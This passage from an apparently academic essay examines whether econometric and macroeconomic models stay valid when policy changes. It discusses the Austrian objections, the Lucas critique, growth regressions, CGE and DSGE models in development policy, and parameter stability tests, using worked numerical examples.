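Hoppe goes further and says that people must regard their own actions as uncaused. But an action can be unpredictable and still have a cause, as he partly concedes. He allows that a mind like God's might find constant causes behind every human action, in which case freedom would be an illusion, though one that people cannot do without. Israel quotes a similar remark from Mises's *Theory and History* about what a superhuman intelligence might understand, and concludes that the division between natural and social science is methodologically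 necessary but not an absolute truth. On this reading, the Austrian claim is about what human researchers can find out, so it is reasonable to ask how much they can find out in a given case.

### Averages, limits and short periods

Hoppe intends his argument to cover statistical regularities as well as exact laws, and totals for a whole economy as well as single decisions. But an analyst may be able to predict an average without being able to predict what any one person will do. Suppose 1,000 district officials each put half of their road money into the roads, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding a way round the auditors during the year and then putting in nothing. Nobody can say which officials will find one, but if they search separately, the number who succeed will nearly always be between 36 and 64, so the average share spent on roads will end up between 0.468 and 0.482.

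The 5 per cent is itself a constant, and Hoppe would object that nobody is entitled to assume it. But it only needs to be roughly right. If the true chance were 10 per cent, the average share would be about 0.45, still close to the 0.5 of the past. A more serious difficulty is that officials talk to each other. If one of them finds a trick and half of the others copy it, the average drops to about 0.25. Averages therefore protect a prediction against discoveries that people keep to themselves, but not against discoveries that spread. Castañeda and Guerrero reply to the Austrians that economists can model this kind of learning too.

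Some predictions hold even if behaviour changes. Whatever officials do, the share of the extra money they spend on roads must be between none and all of it. If each unit spent raises the index by 1, and officials leave the ordinary road budget alone, 10 extra units will raise the index by between 0 and 10. The index could even fall if officials took the extra money as an opportunity to steal from the ordinary budget as well. The range is wide but still useful. A ministry that needs a rise of 12 to make the roads passable in the rainy season can rule out this policy without knowing anything about officials' habits.

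Behaviour is easier to predict over shorter periods because people have less time to learn. If in any month there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody makes a discovery that changes how officials behave, the chance that nobody makes one is 94 per cent over three months and only 30 per cent over five years. But people can also learn from the announcement of the policy itself, however short the period. Lucas's temporary tax surcharge changed spending in its first year for that reason.

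These figures are invented, and a real analyst would need evidence for them. The Austrian argument doesn't provide it, because it shows only that behaviour might change in ways nobody foresees. The value of a prediction depends on how often such changes happen and how much difference they make.

### How Mises differs from Lucas

Lucas wanted economists to find relationships that survive a change of policy, but Mises thought no such relationships existed. If $s$, the officials' share, is unstable, an economist who follows Lucas will study how it depends on the chance of an audit. Mises would regard any number from that study as just another historical fact. Israel therefore calls the search for equations with constant coefficients futile, and says that Lucas, though not a follower of Mises, found a Misesian truth without accepting its consequences.

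In *An Austrian Version of the Lucas Critique*, Basse (2006) says instead that Lucas goes further than Mises. Lucas's argument implies that even if constant relationships existed before a policy change, they would break down after it. Lucas's position seems stronger in giving a specific reason to expect a break when policy changes, and Mises's in denying that any more durable relationships lie underneath.

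Basse's main historical case is the Phillips curve. The original study used British data on wages and unemployment from 1861 onwards. For much of that time the gold standard controlled the creation of money, so people had no reason to expect a central bank to cause inflation on purpose. The trade-off seems to have been a real relationship with a limited range. Economists found it in data covering many decades, and it collapsed in the 1970s after a change in monetary policy that an economist could have identified as dangerous beforehand. Mises could still cite the collapse as proof that the trade-off had never been a law.

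### Constancy within limits

Hoppe treats a regression equation as either a description of past data or a universal law. Economists usually need something in between, a relationship that holds for a certain range of policies, places and years. The philosopher James Woodward, whose account of causation draws on the early econometricians, requires a causal relationship to hold under some interventions, but not necessarily all. The link between gas pedal and speed in Haavelmo's example would qualify as causal, even though it has little autonomy. Hoover says in his 2005 survey that prediction requires background conditions uniform enough for a relationship to hold beyond the data, and he regards that as a weak assumption.

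Mises himself supplies some evidence that constancy is a matter of degree. He criticises earlier writers who saw that some statistics about human conduct changed slowly and decided that they did not change at all. His example is the mortality table, which changes because violence, diet and medicine affect how long people live. Mises is right that such a table contains no law, but an insurer can still use it if death rates change slowly. If death rates at each age fall by 1.5 per cent a year, last year's table will be wrong by only about 1.5 per cent. A table left unrevised for twenty years would overstate deaths by about a third.

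Constancy may also vary between areas of life. Petrusek (1991), in *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, argues that only the everyday, routine and repetitive side of social life is predictable. Development policy often deals with that side, for instance when a ministry wants to know how many families will walk an extra kilometre to a clinic. But policy also often aims to change routines, and then Petrusek's limit applies.

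An Austrian economist could fairly ask how anyone knows the limits within which a relationship holds before a policy exceeds them. Basse, who is sympathetic to the Austrians, suggests a partial answer by urging them to use Chow tests, in which an economist fits the same equation to the years before and after a policy change and checks whether the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. A series of these tests could show which relationships have survived earlier reforms, but it can't establish that they will survive a kind of reform no government has tried.

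### Where the constants might be

The Austrians look for constants in individual people and find none. According to Hoover's *Microfoundations and the Ontology of Macroeconomics* (2006), Lucas also assumed that any deep parameters must describe individuals. Hoover thinks that relationships between aggregates, such as output or the general level of interest rates, can have their own deep parameters.

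One of his examples comes from John Maynard Keynes. People hold money when interest rates are below what they consider normal, because they expect rates to rise and bonds to lose value. When rates are above that level they hold bonds, so each person switches abruptly from one to the other. But people disagree about what is normal, so the total amount of money held changes smoothly as rates change. Suppose their views are spread evenly between 2 and 6 per cent. At a market rate of 4 per cent half of them hold money, and at 3 per cent three quarters do. If two people exchange opinions about what is normal, both may behave differently, but the total stays the same because it depends on the spread of opinions and not on any one person's behaviour staying constant.

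A policy can still change the spread. If a central bank kept interest rates at 2 per cent for ten years, most people would probably come to think of 2 per cent as normal, and the whole curve would move. Hoover's argument therefore gives researchers more places to look for stable relationships, but it does not guarantee that the ones they find will hold under a given policy.

Institutions can also keep an aggregate stable. Where employers deduct income tax from wages, a higher tax rate raises revenue in the first month almost regardless of what workers think of it, so an analyst can base a short-term prediction on the payroll system. Revenue depends much more on workers' attitudes where they have to file and pay the tax themselves. Even with payroll deduction, some workers may move over several years to jobs where the employer pays in cash, and the prediction will then depend on their decisions.

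### What the Austrians allow

Mises made an exception to his denial of constant relations for praxeology, the part of economics that he thought people could deduce from the concept of action without data. In a standard example, if rent control holds rents below the level that would balance supply and demand, people will want to rent more homes than landlords offer. The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In a passage reprinted in *The Mises Reader Unabridged*, Mises remarks that people who begin by discussing the lessons of a particular import duty are very soon discussing the general theory of trade. He took this to mean that experience can't settle such disputes without theory.

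The Austrians also accept historical research. Hoppe thinks empirical researchers can reconstruct afterwards what people knew and wanted to achieve, so a careful study of how a past programme turned out is legitimate as long as nobody presents its coefficients as laws. Mises grants that statistics can occasionally "render important services in planning for the future", though he holds that nothing directly valid about the future can be drawn from them. It is hard to see how they could help unless some behaviour lasted for a while. Basse says more openly that many Austrians may accept that people behave fairly steadily when other things are equal.

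This kind of reasoning would have helped the minister with the road money somewhat. Officials who are less likely to be caught have no new reason to steal less, so the share they don't steal would be unlikely to rise above the 0.5 of the lottery years under the new policy. The analyst's prediction of 5 is therefore better read as an upper limit, with the true effect between 0 and 5. If the programme is worth its cost only when the index rises by at least 3, the minister still doesn't know whether to adopt it, and deduction alone can't narrow the range further.

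## Why are macro models of economic development especially exposed?

A finance ministry deciding how much to spend usually needs to know the size of an effect as well as its direction, so governments and aid agencies use models of the whole economy. Every such model holds some numbers fixed. Development policy is unusually likely to change those numbers because it often aims to change how an economy works, for example by moving people from farms to factories or bringing banks to villages that have never had one. Gibson (2005) points out in *Empirical Modeling and Data Problems in Development* that statistical models fitted to an economy's past assume a stable structure, while most development policies explicitly aim to change it. Gibson calls the Lucas critique a weaker variant of this objection. Lucas's argument relies on changes in people's expectations, but a successful development programme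 also changes the jobs, markets and technology available to them.

Poor data makes these models more exposed. Planning models rely on one country's short record, growth regressions make up for short records by comparing many countries, and general equilibrium models start from the accounts of a single year. Each approach depends on something different staying constant.

### Planning models

From the 1950s to the 1970s, many governments drew up national plans with the help of models of saving, investment and imports. A macroeconometric planning model estimates these relationships from the country's own past and then calculates what it would take to reach the plan's targets. The simplest version needs only two fixed numbers, the share of income that the country saves and the amount of investment $k$ that it takes to raise yearly income by one unit:

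$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{\text{investment as a share of income}}{k}.$$

Suppose $k$ has been 4 and the country saves 15 per cent of its income. A plan for 6 per cent growth needs investment of 24 per cent of income, so the planners ask foreign donors for the missing 9 per cent.

The aid itself may change both numbers. If a donor pays for clinics that the health ministry was going to build anyway, the government can redirect its own money to salaries. If national saving falls to 12 per cent of income as a result, investment is 21 per cent and growth is 5.25 per cent. The other number, $k$, also depends on behaviour, because it is calculated from what the government spent, not what it built. If 3.2 units of actual roads and machines raise income by one unit, and officials have been diverting a fifth of the money, the measured $k$ is 4. If they divert 36 per cent of the larger budget, $k$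 rises to 5 and growth falls to 4.2 per cent.

Gibson gives a similar explanation for the poor record of planning models. The models assumed that people would not adjust to policy, which made policy look unrealistically effective, and economists came to regard them as failures.

The estimates were weak even when behaviour did not change. A country that became independent in 1960 had at most fifteen years of its own annual figures by 1975, and critics at the time complained that the figures were unreliable and revised too often. In Sri Lanka, for example, statisticians usually estimated the construction industry's output from imports of materials, so a regression of construction on imports would have fitted very well without showing anything about construction.

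Large informal sectors, in which people work and trade without registering with the state, also distort measured saving and investment. A farming family invests when it clears land or digs an irrigation channel, but Gibson notes that national accounts often record informal investment as consumption, so the family appears to save less than it does. If a credit programme leads the family to hire a registered contractor for its next channel, measured saving and investment will rise even if the family builds no more channels than before.

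Economists also applied models developed for rich countries to poor ones. These models often left out the informal sector and shortages of skilled workers and foreign currency. For example, an investment equation from a rich country may predict that firms will buy more machines when interest rates fall. But if the machines come from abroad and the central bank has no dollars to sell, firms may buy few extra machines even when loans are cheaper.

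The best defence of planning models is that planners can use them to check a plan for consistency. A planner who knows roughly how much imported steel a factory needs can work out that ten factories would use up the country's foreign currency. Gibson reports that some economists consider macroeconometric models more useful for analysis than for prediction, provided their adjustment mechanisms are transparent and reasonable.

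### Growth regressions

Comparing countries is one way to make up for short national records. A cross-country growth regression treats each country as one observation:

$$g_i = X_i\beta + Z_i\gamma + \delta p_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the growth of income per person in country $i$ over a decade or more. $X_i$ contains standard causes of growth such as saving and population growth, $Z_i$ contains other causes the researcher thinks important, and $p_i$ is a policy, such as the average tariff. The coefficient $\delta$ is meant to measure the policy's effect on growth. The researcher assumes it is the same in every country, and anyone who uses it for advice also assumes it stays the same over time.

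A trade reform could easily change it. Suppose the countries in the data lowered their tariffs permanently, and firms responded by building factories to produce for export. If a government now lowers tariffs only because a lender insists, firms may expect the tariffs to return and not build the factories. The effect of the tariff cut will then be smaller than $\delta$ implies.

Rodríguez (2007), in *Policymakers Beware*, says that governments and their advisers have widely used the results of such regressions to make economic policy for developing countries. In one well-known example from 1996, Robert Barro concluded that Western countries would help poor nations more by exporting property rights and free markets than by exporting democracy.

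In *Growth Empirics and Reality*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) argue that growth regressions, as economists usually run them, cannot support policy advice. They ask whether it makes sense to assume that a change in a civil liberties index affects growth equally in the United States and Russia. Any statistical study has to assume that its units have something in common, but this assumption is much harder to defend for countries than for households in one city. An economist advising Tanzania on trade needs a reason to think that trade affects growth there as it does in the other countries in the data. Several studies using different methods have found that a single linear model does not fit all countries.

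Brock and Durlauf also object that theories of growth are open-ended, meaning that one can be true without making any other false. Trade may affect growth, and so may inequality, geography or trust between citizens. By their count, researchers had proposed well over 90 possible causes, while at most about 120 countries had usable data. There are about $10^{27}$ ways to choose a set of regressors from 90 candidates, and the coefficient on tariffs may differ in each.

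Some economists responded by keeping only the causes whose coefficients held up across many regressions. Ross Levine and David Renelt required the sign to stay the same, and Xavier Sala-i-Martin required statistical significance in 95 per cent of the regressions. But a genuine cause can fail these tests. If good courts encourage trade and trade raises growth, countries with better courts will tend to trade more. Adding a measure of court quality to the regression can then make the coefficient on trade unstable, even though trade does raise growth.

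### Why significance does not rank policies

Even if a researcher finds the right regression, a minister still has to choose between policies. Economists have often recommended policies with statistically significant coefficients, which usually means that the estimate is at least about twice its standard error. Durlauf (2003), in *Policy Evaluation and Empirical Growth Research*, a Central Bank of Chile working paper, argues that this rule has no logical basis as a guide to policy.

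A minister might have to choose between two reforms that cost the same. The first is estimated to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, with a standard error of 0.02. The second is estimated to add 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.7. Only the first estimate is statistically significant. But if the estimates and standard errors describe what the minister should believe about the two effects, the second reform has about a 90 per cent chance of being better, and its expected gain is ten times as large.

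Durlauf shows that the rule makes sense only if the policymaker values a reform at its estimated effect minus exactly twice the standard error, which gives 0.06 for the first reform and −0.4 for the second. A cautious government might have preferences a little like this, but there is no reason why the multiple should be two. A government that fears unrest might care mainly about the risk that growth will turn negative, which depends on how fast the economy is already growing.

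Durlauf argues that the minister needs a probability distribution for growth under each policy, to weigh against the government's aims. He proposes to calculate it by Bayesian model averaging. The researcher runs many regressions with different sets of causes, weights each by how well it fits and how plausible it was beforehand, and averages the results. Disagreement between the regressions adds to the reported uncertainty.

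He tries this on data covering the 1960s to the 1980s. In an ordinary regression on all countries, each additional 1 per cent of GDP in the government's budget surplus is associated with 0.10 points of extra growth a year, with a standard error of 0.03. When he averages across models and lets Latin American countries have their own coefficients, the figure for Latin America is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.04. Using Latin American data alone, it is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.06. A finance minister in Lima would be much less sure of the benefits of a surplus from this last estimate than from the one for all countries.

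Durlauf says he recommends caution, not nihilism, and Brock and Durlauf still think growth regressions are useful for finding patterns that suggest theories or deserve a closer look in particular countries. That seems a fair defence. Model averaging is an improvement, since it makes the uncertainty visible. But every regression in the average uses data from the old policies, so if a reform changes how firms respond, all of them can be wrong in the same direction.

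### When governments choose policies for a reason

Even if every country responded to policy in the same way, growth regressions would still have a problem, because governments do not choose policies at random. The economist Dani Rodrik showed in *Normalizing Industrial Policy* (2008) that a policy can work well and still have a negative coefficient. His model concerns subsidies to different industries, but it is easy to restate for two countries.

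Both countries would grow at 6 per cent a year if their markets worked perfectly. They don't, perhaps because banks refuse to lend to new industries, and a fraction $m$ of that growth is lost. A subsidy can undo a fraction $h$ of the damage. It also has a cost of $3h^2$ percentage points of growth, because officials make mistakes and firms lobby for favours. Growth is therefore

$$g = 6\,[1 - m(1-h)] - 3h^2.$$

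With these numbers, growth is fastest when $h = m$. Suppose both governments know this and choose accordingly.

| | Growth lost to market failure ($m$) | Subsidy ($h$) | Growth without subsidy | Growth with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.80% | 4.92% |
| Country B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.40% | 3.48% |

The subsidy raises growth in both countries. But a researcher who can't observe $m$ sees only that the country with the larger subsidy grows more slowly. The line through the two points has a slope of −3.6, so the researcher predicts that Country B would grow at 5.64 per cent if it abolished the subsidy. In fact its growth would fall to 2.40 per cent.

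If there were instead no market failures, the subsidies went to ministers' friends, and growth were $5.64 - 3.6h$, the two countries would still grow at 4.92 and 3.48 per cent, but abolishing the subsidies would be good advice. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether a government is doing its best or wasting money. Rodrik applied the argument to growth regressions in *Why We Learn Nothing from Regressing Economic Growth on Policies* (2012).

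As in Haavelmo's example of the banks and the interest rate, the coefficient of −3.6 would also change if governments began to give subsidies for some other reason.

To separate a policy's effect on growth from other causes, economists usually look for an instrumental variable, something that shifts the policy but affects growth in no other way. Good ones are hard to find for whole countries. Jeffrey Frankel and David Romer used a country's land area to isolate the effect of trade. Brock and Durlauf reply that larger countries may also be more ethnically divided or spend more on their armies, and that nobody can rule out all such links when the list of possible causes of growth is open-ended.

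Rodrik seems too pessimistic in doubting that even a valid instrument would help much. He argues that it would reveal the effects of subsidies given for reasons unrelated to an industry's needs, while the debate is about subsidies that governments give deliberately. The one study of this kind that he found, by Chiara Criscuolo and colleagues, used changes in European Union rules that altered which British firms could receive state aid. Grants substantially raised investment and employment, but not productivity, and an ordinary regression had understated their effect, as Rodrik's model would predict. A ministry could learn something from this about how firms respond to a grant, but much less about which firms its own officials would choose, which is the main worry in many countries. Critics of industrial policy argue that once a government hands out support, business people spend their time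 in the capital asking for favours. Rodrik takes this seriously but was surprised to find little sign of it in Uruguay, so an analyst can't safely assume the same amount of waste everywhere.

### Computable general equilibrium models

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model calculates the prices and quantities at which supply equals demand in every market in an economy. It starts from a social accounting matrix, a square table in which each group, such as farms, factories, poor households or the government, has a row for what it receives and a column for what it pays. The modeller adds equations for how firms and households respond to prices, then calibrates the model by setting the parameters so that it reproduces the table. Calibration needs only one year of accounts.

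A CGE model is attractive because it can trace a policy's effects through the whole economy. In an example from the World Bank's page *Macro-Modeling At The World Bank*, a subsidy reform improves the government's budget, but it also changes prices, what people buy, which workers firms want and who earns what. The model combines these effects. Gibson thinks such models became popular partly because developing countries rarely have the data that classical statistics requires.

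But a table for one year shows only what people bought at that year's prices. How they would respond to different prices depends on elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 per cent. Suppose households in the table spent 100 on imported rice and 300 on local rice, and a proposed tariff would make imported rice 10 per cent more expensive relative to local rice. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the quantity of imports relative to local rice falls by about 5 per cent. If it is 3, the fall is about 25 per cent. A model with either elasticity reproduces the table exactly, so the fit is no evidence for either value. The modeller has to find the elasticity elsewhere, often in studies of other countries.

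Development policy can change elasticities too. Before a district has a road, a 10 per cent rise in the price of maize might lead its farmers to sell only 2 per cent more, because they can't get any more to market. With a road they might sell 8 per cent more. A model that keeps the old elasticity of 0.2 will underestimate how much farmers gain from the road, and from any later rise in prices.

Results also depend on the model's closure, its assumption about how saving and investment come to be equal. Suppose the government borrows to build 100 of new infrastructure. If the model fixes total saving, private investment must fall by 100, and output hardly changes that year. If output can rise instead, and households save a quarter of any extra income, output rises by 400 in a simple economy without taxes or trade. We can't tell from the national accounts which assumption is right, and the answer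 may well differ between a country at full employment and one with many people out of work.

Gibson concedes that nobody can evaluate a simulation model rigorously by the standards of classical statistics, and that the main test is whether it resembles the economy it represents. He defends these models on the grounds that policymakers can see how a good one works, that building one means reconciling inconsistent statistics, and that modellers can change doubtful numbers and see how the results change. If removing a fuel subsidy hurts city households more than farmers under every plausible elasticity, a ministry can plan compensation without knowing which elasticity is correct.

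### How institutions use these models now

Development agencies now routinely use CGE models. The World Bank reports using its MANAGE-WB framework in over 100 countries within five years, and Beyene, Britz and colleagues documented it in *The MANAGE-WB Applied General Equilibrium Model of the World Bank* (2025). The International Monetary Fund published its own model for climate, energy and trade policy, *IMF-ENV*, in the same year. Agencies also still use models from the older econometric tradition. According to *The Macroeconomic Implications of Climate Change Impacts and Adaptation Options*, by Abalo, Boehlert and colleagues, many of the World Bank's country reports on climate and development estimate climate damage with the Bank's macrostructural model, which combines economic theory with equations estimated from past data.

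National ministries often build their models with outside help. Bhutan's Ministry of Finance (2026) describes a climate model that it prepared with a foreign expert and money from international donors. The model uses accounts for 2017, so it describes the economy as it was before the pandemic. A separate appendix lists the elasticities.

*From Poverty to Prosperity and Well-Being* (United Nations Development Programme, 2026) describes how UNDP filled gaps in the data for a CGE model of 125 countries and regions. The model divides households in each into five groups, from poorest to richest. The surveys used to divide labour income between these groups cover only 26 countries, and those for capital income only 20. For the other countries, the model uses the average of "donor" countries in the same region and at a similar level of human development. This is better than copying numbers from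 a rich country, but two countries with similar incomes may still respond differently to the same reform.

Some simplifications affect the people the model is meant to describe. UNDP assumes that every household must cover a minimum level of consumption before choosing how to spend the rest. UNDP sets this minimum as a share of total consumption that is higher in poorer countries but the same for rich and poor households within each country. The poorest fifth of households probably have much less room to cut back than the richest, so the model may understate how much a rise in food prices would hurt them.

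UNDP acknowledges that its model compares the economy before and after a change but does not trace the path between them, has no financial sector, and uses a base year, 2023, that precedes the latest energy and food price shocks. The next planned version will let capital build up from year to year. That would help with timing, but it would not by itself allow elasticities to change with policy. The World Bank's framework goes a little further because it has an option to update household demand parameters as incomes grow. This deals with one predictable kind of change, and only if the modeller already knows the rule it follows.

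The World Bank describes its CGE models as tools for comparing scenarios, and its 2022 guide to its climate policy models lists unresolved problems, including that adding up local events tends to mute their effects. A flood that destroys a district's only bridge may be a disaster there but barely show up in national output. *The Limits of CGE Modelling* (2025), a harsher critique from the Centre for Future Work, an Australian think tank, argues that weak theory and data can make the models inappropriate or even useless for some policy questions, and that their versatility encourages people to use them anyway.

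Modellers can answer part of this criticism by running the model with a range of elasticities and reporting all the results. For the district without a road, they might try 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and find that the benefits hardly vary. But they would still miss the elasticity of 0.8 that applies once the road is open, unless they had a reason to expect it.

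## Do models of optimising households and firms solve the problem?

If a model explained why the farmers sold so little before they had a road, a modeller could use it to foresee that their elasticity would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. From the late 1970s, many macroeconomists tried to do something similar for whole economies. They estimated what people want and what firms can produce, rather than what people do, and worked out from these what people would do under any policy. They hoped that a new tax would change what a household buys without changing its preferences.

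### Working out decision rules from preferences

The modeller assumes certain preferences for households, a certain technology for firms, and rational expectations for everyone. The modeller then derives the decision rules that people would follow under the current policy rule, and chooses the numbers describing preferences and technology so that the derived behaviour fits the data. To evaluate a new policy, the modeller keeps those numbers, puts in the new policy rule and derives the decision rules again. In Lucas's notation, this gives the whole function $\theta(\lambda)$, even for a country whose data cover only one point of it.

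Take a household deciding how much to spend this year. If it has already made the best possible plan, it can't gain by moving a little spending from this year to next. When the interest rate rises, waiting pays better, so the household moves some spending until it can't gain any more. In a simple economy where households buy everything that firms produce, this gives approximately

$$y_t = E_t(y_{t+1}) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,[\,i_t - E_t(\pi_{t+1})\,],$$

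where $y$ is output, $i$ the interest rate, $\pi$ inflation, and $\gamma$ a measure of how much the household dislikes uneven spending. If $\gamma$ is 2, a rise of one point in the interest rate lowers this year's spending by half a per cent relative to next year's. The central bank appears in the equation only through $i$ and through what people expect, and $\gamma$ itself describes tastes.

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) sets out the textbook model that contains this equation. The model has two other equations, one for how firms set prices and one for how the central bank sets the interest rate. It is about the smallest example of a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, in which people plan over time, random shocks hit the economy, and prices and quantities in all markets are determined together.

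A still smaller version shows how the remedy works in numbers. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, use one equation for inflation and one for the central bank:

$$\pi_t = \beta E_t(\pi_{t+1}) - i_t + \varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t-1}, \qquad i_t = \delta\pi_t.$$

An oil price shock $\varepsilon$ raises inflation by one point in the quarter it happens and by one point in the next. Inflation also depends on what people expect it to be next quarter, with a weight of $\beta = 0.99$. The central bank raises the interest rate by $\delta = 1.1$ points for each point of inflation.

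We can solve the model backwards from the second quarter, when people expect no inflation afterwards, so $\pi = 1/(1+1.1)$, or 0.48. In the first quarter they foresee this 0.48, so inflation is $(1 + 0.99 \times 0.48)/2.1$, or 0.70. An econometrician who measured the effect of oil shocks in this economy would find 0.70 in the first quarter. But this estimate is a reduced form, because it depends on the bank's $\delta$ as well as on $\beta$.

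Suppose the bank decides to hold the interest rate constant whatever happens. The modeller sets $\delta$ to zero and solves again. Inflation is 1 in the second quarter and $1 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.99$ in the first. The modeller can predict this without anyone having seen a central bank behave this way. The prediction is right as long as $\beta$ and the effect of the interest rate are the same under both rules, and people understand the new rule from the first day.

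Central banks now use DSGE models with dozens of equations, and some banks have been confident that these models avoid the Lucas critique. *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, by the historian of economics Sergi, quotes a Bank of Israel technical report that calls the bank's model immune to the critique because it rests on individual decisions. It also quotes a technical report from the Swiss National Bank that makes a similar argument more cautiously.

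Sergi traces this confidence to Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who published an influential model of the American business cycle in 1982. Their model had no government, yet they argued that others could use it to evaluate policies, because preferences and technology would not change with the policy rule. They took many of the model's values from other studies, which makes sense only if those values are the same everywhere, and they never directly tested whether the values were stable. Beth Ingram and Eric Leeper objected in 1990 that this repeated the mistake Lucas had found in the older models. If policy affects people's decisions, then values calibrated in a model without policy already reflect the country's policy at the time.

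### How deep are the deep parameters?

DSGE models usually contain some numbers that describe neither tastes nor technology. In many of these models, a fixed share of firms can change their prices in any quarter and the rest have to wait. Economists add this assumption because prices in real economies are slow to change, but it doesn't explain why a firm waits.

Suppose a firm finds it worth printing a new price list only when its prices are 4 per cent out of date. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, the firm prints one every 24 months, so about one firm in eight changes its prices in a given quarter. With inflation at 12 per cent, it prints one every 4 months, and three firms in four change their prices each quarter. A central bank that lets inflation rise will therefore change a number that the model holds fixed. (The firm's tolerance of 4 per cent might change as well, but the direction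 is clear.)

Economists who use DSGE models have raised this problem themselves. Charles Plosser, who helped to develop the approach that Kydland and Prescott started, said in 2012 that assumptions about slow adjustment of prices and wages violate Lucas's requirement whenever they don't reflect the incentives people face. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez examined in 2007 whether the supposedly structural parameters stay constant. Sergi counts them among the economists who blame instability on how these models treat the monetary policy rule and prices and wages that adjust slowly. Samuel Hurtado, who worked at an institution that uses DSGE models for policy, also concluded in 2014 that they are vulnerable to the Lucas critique.

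Even where tastes are constant, adding people together can make the parameters depend on policy. Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide showed this for models that treat all the households in a country as one. In an invented example, each of 100 people has a lowest wage they will work for, which never changes. When take-home pay is 100, 95 people work, and a 10 per cent rise would add 2 more. When take-home pay is 80, only 80 work, and a 10 per cent rise would add 8 more.

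An economist who treats the 100 people as a single household would estimate an elasticity of about 0.2 while pay is 100, and would call it a preference. If the government then brings in a tax that lowers take-home pay to 80, the economist will predict a fall in employment of about 4 per cent, but employment will fall by 16 per cent. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the tax has moved take-home pay to a level where many more people are undecided about working. In Hoover's example of interest rates, differences between people made the total more stable than any one person's behaviour, but here they make it less stable.

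A modeller can respond to each problem by adding detail, such as a cost of changing prices or several types of worker. This often helps, but each new parameter needs evidence, and a poor country with fifteen years of national accounts will not have much. The added detail may also be wrong, so economists eventually have to check the parameters against what happened when policies changed.

### A test on American data

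In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (1999), Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, made one of the most direct comparisons between models built on optimisation and older models without it. They used quarterly American data from 1966 to 1997 to test whether the optimising models had been more stable through changes in monetary policy.

Estrella and Fuhrer first looked for changes in the policy itself. They estimated a rule for how the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) set interest rates up to the autumn of 1979, when its new chairman, Paul Volcker, turned to fighting inflation, and used it to predict later rates. The rule's typical error more than doubled, from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points. One of two formal tests also detected a break in 1979, but the other didn't. They allowed for further breaks in 1982, when the Fed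 returned to its earlier operating procedures, and in 1987, when Alan Greenspan became chairman.

They then compared models with one equation for inflation and one for output. In the forward-looking model, which came from published work that derived it from optimisation, inflation and output depend on their expected future values. In the backward-looking model, they depend only on the past. Lucas's argument should apply to the backward-looking model, because its coefficients reflect the expectations people formed under the old policy.

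The table gives the probability of finding differences at least as large as those observed if the parameters of the inflation and output equations had not changed. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence that the parameters changed.

| Model | 1966–79 against 1979–82 | 1966–79 against 1979–87 | 1966–79 against 1979–97 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
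| Forward-looking | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.0015 | 0.013 |

The result is nearly the opposite of what a reader of Lucas would expect. The backward-looking model also fitted much better. After 1979, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation, compared with −0.90 for the plain forward-looking model.

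There are good reasons not to give this result too much weight. The plain forward-looking model failed only because the average levels of inflation and output had shifted. When Estrella and Fuhrer let those averages change, they could no longer reject stability, but mainly because the model fitted so badly that almost any slope was compatible with the data. When they treated the date of the break as unknown, the backward-looking model failed too, with a p-value of about 0.02, though far less badly than its rivals. When they tested the bank's rule together with the other equations, no model was stable over the whole period.

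The test covers two small forward-looking models from the 1990s, and central banks have since adopted much larger ones. It still refutes the claim that deriving a model from optimisation is enough to keep its parameters stable when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer explain that such a model can be wrong about what people want, the limits they face or how they form expectations, and a change of policy can then shift its parameters as easily as any other model's.

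Thomas Lubik and Paolo Surico argued in 2010 that tests of this kind can mislead when the size of random shocks changes at the same time as the policy. After allowing for this, they found that the Lucas critique did apply to models without optimising foundations. But according to Sergi, they thought it also applied to DSGE models.

### What a stability test can miss

The British econometrician David Hendry and others connected with the London School of Economics developed a related test of whether a relationship stays the same when the process generating its inputs changes. To test Lucas's claim about the consumption equation, an economist finds a date when household income began to behave differently, for instance when it became much less steady, and checks whether the response of spending to income changed at the same date. In Lucas's example, the first-year response should fall from 0.43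 to 0.27. If it stays at 0.43, households are not using the kind of forecast Lucas described. Economists call a relationship that passes such a test superexogenous.

Neil Ericsson and John Irons surveyed the evidence in 1995 and concluded that the Lucas critique had little support in practice. Hendry (2000) offers an explanation in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*. He argues that most large forecasting failures happen because the average level of a variable shifts, not because people change how they respond.

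Suppose inflation averages 4 per cent, and 0.8 of any deviation from this average carries over to the next year. The carry-over then drops to 0.3 without anyone noticing. After a year of 5 per cent inflation, a forecaster still using 0.8 predicts 4.8 per cent instead of 4.3. After a year of 3 per cent, the forecaster predicts 3.2 instead of 3.7. These errors are modest and tend to cancel out. But if the average jumps from 4 to 8 per cent, the forecasts will be too low year after year, and the errors will be easy to notice.

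Hendry thinks that sensible people in a world of such jumps will forecast with a rule that recovers quickly from mistakes, such as expecting next year's inflation to equal this year's. They will not try to form rational expectations, because they can't know in advance how the economy will change. When policy changes inflation, their forecasts change but the rule doesn't, so the parameters that depend on the rule stay the same. This is plausible for people whose only information is past inflation, but less so for a household that has read in the newspaper that its tax surcharge will end in December.

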